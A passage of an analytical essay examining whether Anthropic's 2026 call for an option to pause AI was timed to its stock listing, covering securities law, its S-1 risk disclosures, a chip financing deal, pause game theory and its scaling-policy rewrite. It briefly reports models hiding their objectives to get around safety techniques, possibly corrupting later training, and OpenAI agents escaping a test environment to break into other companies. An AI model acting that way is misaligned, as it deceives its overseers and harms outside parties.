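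| Early May | Clark's forecast that AI will probably build its own successor by the end of 2028 | None |
| 7 May | The Anthropic Institute's research agenda | Asks whether companies and governments could slow AI's spread through particular industries |
| May | Clark's speech in London | The world needs a coordinated way to slow down |
| 4 June | The June post | The world should have the option to slow or pause |

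The warning about self-improving AI predated the June post. Amodei had written in January that AI might be only a year or two from building the next generation of AI by itself. In its May agenda, the Institute promised to publish "detailed information" about how much AI tools had sped up Anthropic's work, along with ideas about what recursive self-improvement would mean, Axios reported. Favaro and Clark did both in the June post, four weeks later. The agenda also suggested fire drills for a sudden acceleration in AI, and Clark was already drawing lessons from the Cold War.

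Between January and May, Anthropic's leaders went from calling a slowdown untenable to asking for a way to carry one out. Anthropic's preparations for its stock market listing during those months could explain the change, but so could what it was learning about Claude Mythos's capabilities.

The May statements may deserve more suspicion than the June post, though critics have mostly ignored their timing. By 4 June the private investors had already agreed to invest at a $965 billion valuation, so the post could not change their price. The agenda and Clark's forecast came out three weeks before Anthropic announced that deal, when it was probably still talking to investors.

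Axios called the May agenda "a positioning play" that would strengthen Anthropic's brand before its next model. By that reasoning, the relevant commercial event in June was not the filing but the launch of Claude Fable 5, five days after the post.

### How much a coincidence of dates should count

A short calculation shows why the earlier statements matter. All the numbers in it are made up for illustration.

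Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Anthropic times its warnings to suit its listing. If it does, the reader puts the chance of a warning within three days of the filing, before or after, at 60 per cent. If it doesn't, and it issues a warning every 30 days, the chance that one falls in that seven-day window by luck is 7 in 30, or about 23 per cent.

Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the two chances. The starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the ratio is 60 ÷ 23, or about 2.6. The new odds are therefore about 0.65, a probability of 39 per cent.

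| How often the company issues warnings | Chance that one falls in the window by luck | Reader's new estimate that it times them |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 2% | 89% |
| Every three months | 8% | 66% |
| Every month | 23% | 39% |

A public warning that coincides with a company's stock market listing is damning if the company rarely speaks, but only mildly suspicious if it speaks all the time. Anthropic spoke often in the spring of 2026. It announced in April that Mythos was too dangerous to release, issued several warnings in May, and published the June post and Amodei's policy essay in the first ten days of June.

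A critic who would have been just as suspicious of a warning near the funding round or the launch of Fable 5 must also count the days around those events. Three days either side of 28 May, 1 June and 9 June cover 18 days. A company that issues a warning every 30 days would land on one of those days by chance 60 per cent of the time. Even if a company that times its warnings were certain to land on one, the reader's estimate that the call was timed would rise only from 20 to 29 per cent.

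A critic can fairly reply that we should count calls for a way to slow down, which were rare before May, instead of warnings. That moves Anthropic towards the top of the table. But Clark's London speech shows that the proposal was at least a few days older than the filing, and possibly several weeks older. Anthropic still changed its position in the spring, around the months in which it prepared to list. This looser coincidence is some evidence for the charge, but weaker evidence than the three-day gap that made the headlines would have been.

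### What the law allowed Anthropic to publish

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer shares to the public until it has filed a registration statement. The SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that stirs up investors' interest, even if it never mentions shares. Lawyers call a breach of this rule gun-jumping, and one possible penalty is that buyers can demand their money back.

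A confidential draft does not count as a filing for this purpose, so the ban on offers applied to Anthropic until it filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October. It could then offer shares through its prospectus, the part of the S-1 meant for investors, but it could not sell any until the SEC declared the registration effective.

Several exceptions let a company keep talking in the meantime:

- Rule 135 permits a bare announcement of a planned offering, without the names of the banks or any sales talk. Anthropic issued its notice of 1 June under this rule.
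- Rule 163A protects statements a company makes more than 30 days before the public filing. They must not mention the offering, and the company must take reasonable steps to stop spreading them during the last 30 days.
- Rule 169 protects factual business information of a kind that the company regularly gives to customers and suppliers. It does not extend to forecasts.
- Rule 163B lets a company sound out large professional investors in private, before or after it files.

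The June post came 144 days before the public filing and was about AI research and policy, so Rule 163A is its most natural protection. Rule 169 fits less well because, although the figures on code are facts about the business, the conditional pledge concerns what Anthropic expects to do in future. Under Rule 169, as in the calculation above, a company that has been saying similar things for years gets more benefit of the doubt.

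The best-known cases of publicity causing trouble for a listing happened much closer to the sale of shares. In 2004, the software company Salesforce postponed its listing after a long newspaper article featured its chief executive. That summer, Google reprinted a *Playboy* interview with its founders in its prospectus because the magazine had published it days before the sale. Daniela Amodei's conference remarks about public markets, made on the same day as the June post, arguably came closer than the post to breaching the limits on publicity before a listing.

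Marcus and the other critics called the post well timed but did not call it illegal. The SEC declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November, after finishing its review. This is not an endorsement, as Anthropic had to state on the front of the S-1. If SEC staff asked about the post, the public may soon find out. The agency publishes its letters to companies no earlier than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means the second half of December at the earliest.

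Critics could also point to securities law. Lawyers restrict what executives can say as a share sale approaches, so early June might have been a good time to speak, before the restrictions tightened. But Anthropic did not act as if it was running out of time. Amodei proposed his law on 10 June, defended his views on open-weight models in July, and was still arguing about public trust in August. If the company wanted to impress big investors in June, it could also have met them privately under Rule 163B.

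### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

The S-1 is better evidence of what Anthropic thought investors wanted to hear, because Anthropic wrote it for them. The filing is 335 pages long, and 93 of those pages list risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, told CBS that sprawling lists like this are common.

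Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the risks in the company's filing some of the most extreme in the history of IPOs. Anthropic wrote in the filing that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

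Other passages in the S-1 repeat, in legal language, the June post's worry about compounding faults. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted Anthropic telling investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Anthropic warned that if those models misbehaved, they could introduce flaws into the training of later ones. It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, so it might become worse at measuring whether they behave as intended. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

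Anthropic updated the warning as the sale approached. Rijo reported that on 2 November the company added that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. In a later amendment, Anthropic said it had met that definition.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had nearly the opposite impression from Mills. He thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", since it mentioned the risk to humanity only briefly and in the passive voice. He also thought it was playing down how much it would sacrifice for safety, so as to sound like a normal company. Both writers seem right. Mills was comparing Anthropic with ordinary companies that list their shares, which don't warn of human extinction. Mowshowitz was comparing it with its own essays for the public, which put the matter more forcefully.

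This counts against the timing charge. If Anthropic believed that frightening talk sells shares, it should have used its most frightening language with the people about to buy them. A critic could answer that lawyers tone down whatever they review, or that investors already knew Anthropic's views by October and didn't need to hear them again. If the second answer is right, the June post could still have influenced investors.

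#### What investors learned about a pause

Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it thought the other measures for slowing AI would not work unless the whole industry adopted them. The S-1 therefore gave investors much the same condition as the June post gave its readers.

The emphasis had changed since June, though, when Anthropic said that the world might need time to prepare for recursive self-improvement. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, achieving it is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The two positions are logically compatible, since a company can pursue a technology while wanting everyone to have a way to stop. Still, this is the best evidence in the S-1 for the critics, because it suggests that Anthropic describes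 the same prospect to the public as a danger and to investors as a plan.

Investors also learned from the S-1 who could decide to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, written before the S-1 became public, argued that the filing's governance pages would show how much the case for a pause was worth. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects most of the directors. On other matters, a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes.

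Anthropic warned that ordinary shareholders may find it hard to replace its directors and managers, as noted in Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. People who bought shares in November could do little either to prevent its leaders from joining a pause or to force the company to pause.

#### Why companies warn their own investors

The S-1 includes warnings because securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong, as Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) put it, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a confession. The warnings also protect the company. Buyers can sue if a registration statement is false or leaves out something important, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. If it disclosed a risk that later comes true, it can argue that buyers knew about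 it.

Courts have extended this protection to optimistic forecasts. If a company includes specific warnings with a forecast, a court may decide that no reasonable investor would have relied on the forecast alone. One court did so in 1993 in a case about bonds that financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, because the prospectus had warned that the casino might not earn enough to repay its debt. Congress later wrote a similar protection into law but excluded IPOs, so a company going public has even more reason to spell out the dangers.

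Vague warnings protect a company much less. Courts have also found that a warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility, as an appeals court ruled in 2021 in a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have had this in mind when the company wrote, in a passage quoted by ABC News, that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

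Anthropic would therefore have had good reason to include these warnings whether or not it was sincere. After the June post it could hardly have left them out, since any shareholder who later sued would have quoted the post. The factual statements in the S-1 are more useful to outsiders. Anthropic could owe share buyers a great deal of money if it misled them about how much of its research its models do, so these statements deserve more trust than the same ones on a company website.

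### Whether the warning would raise the share price

Commentators had reasons to expect the June post to hurt the share price. Two days before it appeared, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic must weigh humanity's interests against theirs. On 9 June, PitchBook gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 and expected it to end up between 5.5 and 8.5 once the S-1 was public, so the score could fall much further than it could rise. A post in which the company expected to stop work under certain conditions would have reminded investors of this uncertainty.

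Other parts of the post might have raised the share price. InvestmentNews, like Tham, turned the figure on lines of code into a broader claim about productivity, telling financial advisers that the average Anthropic employee handled "eight times as much output per day" as in 2024. It also described the company as prepared to pause, which is firmer than Anthropic's own wording, "we expect that we would".

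The net effect depends on how seriously investors took each half of the message. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the figures on Claude led investors to value Anthropic 3 per cent higher. Suppose also that the pledge raised their estimate of the chance of a pause by 5 percentage points, and that they expected a pause to cut the company's value by 40 per cent. The expected loss would be 5 per cent of 40 per cent, or 2 per cent, so the post would have raised the value by about 1 per cent, or $9 billion at the June valuation. If the pledge had raised their estimate by 10 percentage points, the post would have lowered the value by about 1 per cent.

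The charge is therefore most plausible if investors believed what Anthropic wrote about Claude and ignored what it wrote about pausing. Marcus could consistently expect this, because he thought Anthropic gave up nothing by making the pledge. Anyone who thinks investors took the pledge seriously has to explain why a company would risk making it just before selling shares.

Anthropic had no public share price in June, so nobody could directly observe the call's effect on it. The sale in November is the nearest thing to a test. SEC policy requires at least 15 days between a public filing and the roadshow, the meetings where a company presents itself to investors. Anthropic waited exactly that long. On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later, it sold 980 million at $83. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per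 share* that the price was above the expected range. The sale was worth about a third more than the original offer would have been at the middle of its range.

The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price, according to Direct Message News. The banks that ran the sale also used their full option to buy another 147 million shares. When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that 1.127 billion shares had been sold, worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price. Existing shareholders sold only about 24 million of these, so nearly all the money went to the company.

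Investors could read warnings about the end of humanity before they bought shares, and the warnings did not deter them, but that doesn't mean the warnings attracted them. According to figures Rijo reported, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, which would have made the shares popular whatever the company said about risk. The share price rose when Anthropic delayed its next model in late November, which suggests that investors don't always punish caution, but one rise is weak evidence because many things move a share price.

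The 24-week gap between the June post and the IPO also counts against the charge. By the time shares went on sale, investors had seen two more quarters of results, the government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the full S-1. Even if Anthropic hoped the post would help the sale, the post can't have accounted for much of the $83 price.

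## The $35 billion chip deal and the charge of inconsistency

On 5 June 2026, the day after the June post, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone finalised $35 billion of financing for chips that Anthropic would use. They announced the deal on 9 June, the same day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public. Critics could object to this without guessing at anyone's motives, because Anthropic seemed to be speeding up within a week of discussing a slowdown.

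### How the financing works

Anthropic did not borrow the $35 billion itself. The borrower is a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up for a single transaction. The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) and Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026) explain the steps:

1. Investors led by Apollo, in partnership with Blackstone, lend money to the vehicle.
2. The vehicle buys tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs and the chipmaker Broadcom helps to build.
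3. The vehicle leases the chips to Anthropic, whose rent pays the lenders.
4. If Anthropic stops paying and the used chips sell for less than the senior lenders are owed, Broadcom covers the difference.

For example, if the senior lenders, who are repaid first, were owed $20 billion and the chips sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would pay the remaining $8 billion.

The Paypers, citing the Financial Times, reported that banks lent about $6 billion at one percentage point above US Treasuries and other investors lent $24 billion at a yield of 5.75 per cent, both with Broadcom's support. It put the cost of a further $4.5 billion of junior debt, which lacked that support, at 8.5 per cent. Junior lenders always charge more because they are repaid last, but these lenders also had to rely on Anthropic's own ability to pay. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on company filings,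 puts Broadcom's guarantee at $29 billion.

The deal pays for more than one gigawatt of computing capacity, starting in mid-2026, at sites operated by the data-centre company Fluidstack. A gigawatt is comparable to the electricity use of about 750,000 homes, according to *Capacity*. The investors' lawyers, Milbank (2026), called the deal the largest private financing ever. According to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026), the lenders will supply the money in stages over several years, and the chips are for both training models and running them for customers.

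### When Anthropic decided to expand

The Cryptonomist (2026) dates the deal's completion to 5 June, though some accounts place the deal in the week after the June post. Latent Space's *Apollo and Blackstone Finalize $35B Package for Anthropic to Lease TPUs* (2026) recorded that Bloomberg's report was circulating by the end of 5 June. The official announcement came on 9 June, and wider coverage followed on 10 June.

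Anthropic had decided on the expansion much earlier. Apollo (2026) said the money was for a "previously-announced capacity expansion". Anthropic had said on 23 October 2025 that it would use up to one million TPUs and expected well over a gigawatt of new capacity in 2026. Three weeks later, Anthropic (2025) announced data centres with Fluidstack in Texas and New York that would open during 2026. In December, Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion of TPU equipment in one quarter and $11 billion more in the next, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*. The Next Web reported that by 29 May, Apollo and Blackstone were offering parts of the debt to other investors and expected to close the deal the following week.

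Anthropic had announced the chip expansion more than seven months before it warned about self-improving AI, and the June deal settled how to pay for it. But Anthropic published the June post when the financing was about to close, did not mention the financing in the post, and went ahead with the deal.

Another agreement is a better example of Anthropic expanding after it knew how capable its newest model was. On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had signed up for several more gigawatts of computing capacity from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027. The next day, it revealed Claude Mythos and its hacking ability.

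The release of Claude Fable 5 is also better evidence of racing than the chip deal, because it came after the warning and did not depend on lenders. Anthropic must have trained the model before 4 June, so releasing it broke no promise about training. But the company had just written that more time to deal with AI's implications would likely be a good thing, and it reduced that time by releasing a stronger model five days later.

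### "Then race ahead anyway"

Memorandum discussed the chip deal alongside the June post and the share filing, and asked which signal to trust from a company that warns the world to slow down "while sprinting harder than ever". It called this a contradiction, but said it might make the warning more credible, because Anthropic was asking for limits on a race it was winning.

David Sacks made the harshest version of the charge without mentioning the chips. In a post quoted by Business Insider, he accused an unnamed lab of comparing its technology to nuclear weapons, threatening half of white-collar jobs and warning that recursive self-improvement could end humanity, only to "race ahead anyway". Gary Marcus similarly said that Anthropic wanted "it both ways" and was using the phrase "least cautious actors" to justify rushing ahead.

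Anthropic said that everyone stopping together would be better than everyone racing, and that stopping alone would accomplish much less. It would have contradicted itself if it had instead said that it should stop now regardless of what its rivals did. A fishing crew can likewise want a limit on everyone's catch in an overfished sea but keep fishing until there is one, because other boats would take whatever it left.

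The chip deal fits this comparison fairly well. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone plan to provide more than 20 gigawatts of capacity through 2028 to frontier labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic had turned down its gigawatt, OpenAI might have taken it.

By the same comparison, the excuse could fail if the first crew would not stop fishing once a limit was in force, because the other crews would then have no reason to believe it.

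### Two labs, two games

Putting numbers on the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game shows when a sincere lab would keep racing. Suppose two labs, A and B, can each pause or race. The tables below use invented numbers. In each cell, the first number is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
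| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Assurance game | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two games differ only in what a lab gets by racing while the other pauses, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the assurance game. A lab that mostly wants to win might value that outcome at 4, while one that worries about losing control of its own AI might value it at 2, because being ahead wouldn't make the AI any safer.

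In both games, each lab gets 3 from a joint pause and 1 from a joint race, so both would rather pause together. But if B is racing, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing, so A races too. A lab can therefore sincerely want a joint pause and still race while the other does. Sacks's description would fit a sincere lab in either game.

#### What inspections can do

Suppose inspectors prove to A that B has stopped. In the assurance game, A gets 3 by pausing and 2 by racing, so it pauses. B reasons the same way, and the pause holds without any punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing, so it races even with proof that B has stopped, because inspections don't change the labs' payoffs.

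Labs in a prisoner's dilemma also need enforcement. If a government imposed a penalty of 2 on any lab that raced while the other paused, the 4 would become a 2, and the first table would turn into the second. Any penalty above 1 would be enough to make a lab prefer pausing.

The other lab can also punish a cheat by going back to racing. Suppose the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma are monthly payoffs during a 12-month pause. A lab that keeps its word gets 12 × 3 = 36. If inspectors catch a cheat after *k* months and both labs race from then on, the cheat gets 4*k* + (12 − *k*), or 12 + 3*k*. This is more than 36 only if the cheat stays hidden for more than eight months, so fast inspections could deter cheating.

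The threat to resume only works if a lab that kept to the pause can catch up with one that secretly continued. Anthropic wrote in the June post that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". If a few months of secret work could decide the race, resuming would come too late.

#### Why labs that want to stop may keep racing

Without inspections, each lab has to guess what the other will do. In the assurance game, if lab A thinks lab B will pause with probability *p*, pausing gives A an average payoff of 3*p*. Racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better for A only if *p* is greater than one half.

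A pause is harder to achieve with more rivals. Suppose A has five rivals and a pause is worthwhile only if all of them stop. If each is 85 per cent likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.85⁵, or about 44 per cent. A would therefore race, even though each rival would probably have stopped.

#### Which game the labs are in

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer if the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in an assurance game. To tell which game the labs are in, we would need to know whether a lab would stop too if it were sure its rivals had stopped.

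Anthropic's conditional pledge in the June post fits an assurance game, but Anthropic also wrote there that the incentive to "defect quietly is enormous," which fits a prisoner's dilemma.

Both could be accurate if the labs want different things. Suppose lab A has the payoffs of the assurance game and lab B has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B would race even if it knew A had stopped, and A would race too because it would expect this. One lab like B is enough to make enforcement necessary. Favaro and Clark asked who would adjudicate a pause but did not propose penalties.

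A national law could supply them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American regulation and then trying to extend it to other countries. It argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. A national law would still leave the problem of how to punish a foreign lab that kept racing.

Leasing the chips doesn't show whether Anthropic would pause when other labs did, would cheat on a pause, or never wanted one, because a lab of any of these kinds would have leased them.

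### Less time to build a pause mechanism

The two tables don't account for time. Somebody has to build a way to verify that labs are complying with a pause while the labs are still racing, and the faster they race, the less time there is to build it.

If the mechanism took three years to build, and AI able to build its own successor were four years away at the current pace, the mechanism would be ready a year before the AI. But if the labs doubled their pace, the AI would arrive in two years, a year before the mechanism. A speedup of nearly this size is realistic. In the June post, Anthropic cited METR's tests of AI models, in which the length of the tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

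The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and put time first among the obstacles to it. Anthropic agreed that the world doesn't have decades to prepare. But a company that believes time is short should also consider how much its own work reduces the time left. This objection holds even if Anthropic is completely sincere and racing is its best response to its rivals.

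The strength of the inconsistency charge depends on how rivals would respond if Anthropic slowed down. Slowing down would gain no time if they would reach self-improving AI on the same date anyway, but it would gain more if Anthropic's releases push them to hurry. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Claude Fable 5 by mid-July, but OpenAI had probably been working on it well before June, so this is weak evidence about the effect of Anthropic's release.

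### How long leases raise the cost of stopping

Racing also requires long contracts, which Anthropic must keep paying for even if it stops racing. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company must pay for much of its contracted cloud computing even if it doesn't use it, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments.

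By November, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations totaled $900.9 billion and ran to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $451.6 billion of that is due before the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue in late November was $81 billion. If a pause froze revenue at that level, the commitments alone would exceed it by about $25 billion a year.

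Anthropic could probably afford this for a while. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand before the IPO, which raised roughly another $90 billion. But revenue might fall during a pause that didn't cover open-weight developers. If it fell by 10 per cent a quarter, as in the earlier example of a freeze, annual revenue would be about $35 billion after two years, and the gap would grow to $71 billion. A long pause would be dangerous for the company unless its customers stayed.

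A bill that comes due whether a company races or pauses can still affect its choice if it can pay only by continuing to grow. So far, Anthropic's commitments have looked affordable because its revenue has grown faster than the cost of the capacity it ordered in advance. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent of revenue a year later. In a long pause, spending could rise relative to revenue again.

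Anthropic can postpone some of the rent, with interest. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for a chip lease. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, added to the debt each quarter, so a billion dollars of postponed rent becomes about $1.09 billion after a year.

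The contracts also give other companies a reason to oppose a pause. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose billions of dollars on its guarantee, and the junior lenders would have no guarantee to cover their losses.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is easier to leave. SpaceX supplies computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, Cape Fear Advisors reported. If Anthropic cancelled, it would owe about $3.75 billion in rent for the notice period, compared with around $37 billion if it had to pay until the end. A lab that expected to pause could seek more contracts like this one, or a clause that suspends its payments during a verified pause. Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic has done so, because it blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it published.

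More chips could also make the end of a pause more dangerous. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who later commented on a draft of the June post, warned that if a ban covered large training runs but let companies keep adding hardware, lifting it could lead to "extraordinarily fast progress" and a more intense international race. A pause that excluded the new data centres would carry this risk, and Anthropic did not specify in the June post whether a pause should cover them.

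### Influence from the frontier

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a lab has to be at the frontier to bring about a pause, because rivals would be unlikely to give up their own progress in exchange for a pause by a company that had already fallen behind. Memorandum argued that a lab that stops investing in compute loses customers and staff, and eventually the ability to do safety research. Anthropic had made part of this case when it announced the TPU expansion in 2025. Most of the reasons it gave were commercial, but it said the chips would also support "more thorough testing, alignment research, and responsible deployment".

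Karnofsky also warned that if a weak rule relied on labs to behave honourably, the people most worried about AI might stop building it while the less worried raced ahead.

Some evidence suggests that a frontier lab's warnings carry weight. According to Axios, the abilities of Claude Mythos jolted the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. This is close to what Anthropic had proposed in June. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

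But an accident at OpenAI may have done more to win them over to the idea of a slowdown than any influence Anthropic gained by staying in front. A week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. According to Axios, OpenAI also helped word the statement.

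A more capable lab can always claim more influence, so the argument from influence could also justify any amount of racing unless its supporters say what would prove it wrong.

The charge of inconsistency depends partly on whether Anthropic needed to lead its rivals or only keep up with them. The conditional pledge addresses developers "at or near the frontier", and a lab that matched its rivals would still have a say in any agreement. Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of other labs' best models when it appeared. That lead helped Anthropic's business, but it is hard to see why a pause required it. However, a company can't control its position that precisely, and one that aimed for second place could easily fall further behind.

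Another question is whether rivals learn caution from Anthropic or only try to beat its models. If they responded to each release by speeding up, Anthropic would be using up the time its influence was supposed to gain. The clearest evidence against the argument would be Anthropic asking to finish one more model when inspections worked and the other labs were ready to stop.

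## Whether the promise to pause cost Anthropic anything

Gary Marcus called Anthropic's June proposal "an incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric" in a post that Business Insider quoted. He thought the company wanted people to talk about an option it did not plan to take, and he predicted that it would hint at China and keep rushing ahead. People who fear AI far more than Marcus does also dismissed the proposal as lip service.

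Anthropic has not had to act on its conditional pledge to pause, because the inspections the pledge depends on do not exist and Anthropic's rivals have not paused. Evidence that the company was sincere has to come from its other actions, before and after June, and from what it gave up to take them.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A pledge to pause is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere lab would lose by making it. Suppose two AI labs each pledge to pause if inspections work and their rivals stop, but only one of them would keep its word. The pledge earns each lab $1 billion of goodwill, and breaking it would cost $20 billion in lost trust. If there is a 2 per cent chance that both conditions are ever met, the insincere lab expects to lose 2 per cent of $20 billion, or $400 million. It still comes out $600 million ahead, so it has reason to make the pledge, and readers can't tell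 from the pledge which lab is sincere.

At a 10 per cent chance of a pause, the expected loss would be $2 billion, and the insincere lab would do better to keep quiet. The break-even point is 5 per cent. The expected loss from the same pledge can change from year to year, depending on how close a real pause seems. If Anthropic helps to build working inspections, it makes an insincere pledge more costly for itself.

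A costly signal is an act whose losses only a sincere party would accept. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) uses education as its example. Employers can learn something about an applicant from a degree even if the courses teach nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get one. Suppose each of the two labs would lose $3 billion in sales and gain $1 billion of goodwill by stopping work alone for three months. The insincere lab won't stop, because it would lose $2 billion overall. The sincere lab will stop if it thinks the added safety is worth more than that.

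A lab that doesn't stop may be insincere, or it may believe that stopping alone would do no good, which is Anthropic's stated view.

### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

The best evidence for Marcus's view is that Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause alone. It did so on 24 February 2026, a hundred days before the June post, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

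Anthropic made the old commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), promising not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and matched each level to abilities that a model might gain. The company wrote that "we will pause training" if a model in training became capable enough to need the third level of security before Anthropic had it. As a last resort, it would delete a model's weights.

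Even then, Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without similar protection. In that case, it said, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promised to delay its own work in only two situations.

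| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | Use equally strong interim measures, or pause training | Explain in a risk report how it decided whether to continue |
| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must acknowledge the risk and lobby for regulation | No promise to delay |
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model | Same as the first row | Delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
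| Strong evidence that every close rival has contained the risk | Same as the first row | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |

Both versions of Anthropic's policy let it keep going in a race against careless rivals. They differ most when the company can't tell what its rivals are doing. Under the old policy, it had to stop unless it had grounds to think that a rival was being reckless. Under the new one, it may continue unless it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind, and Anthropic conceded that it will often lack the information to know this.

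#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to implement the higher safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

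An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. But Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while reckless rivals set the pace, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic could have kept the old rule and used the exception if that situation arose.

Anthropic had introduced the third level of safeguards in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. It therefore kept its promise while that was affordable and dropped it before keeping it became expensive, as an insincere company would have done. Anthropic says in its defence that it could have kept the wording and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It thought this would betray the policy's purpose, so it admitted the problem instead.

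Opinions differed on whether this broke a promise. The AI governance research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, described the original policy as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready in time. An Anthropic employee argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but admitted that people could easily have thought the commitments were firmer. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer gave any weight to labs' safety commitments.

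#### Whether February and June agree

In both February and its June post, Anthropic argued that a careful lab that stops alone hands the lead to less careful ones, and that the important risk is the combined risk from all labs. The condition it set in June is consistent with that argument.

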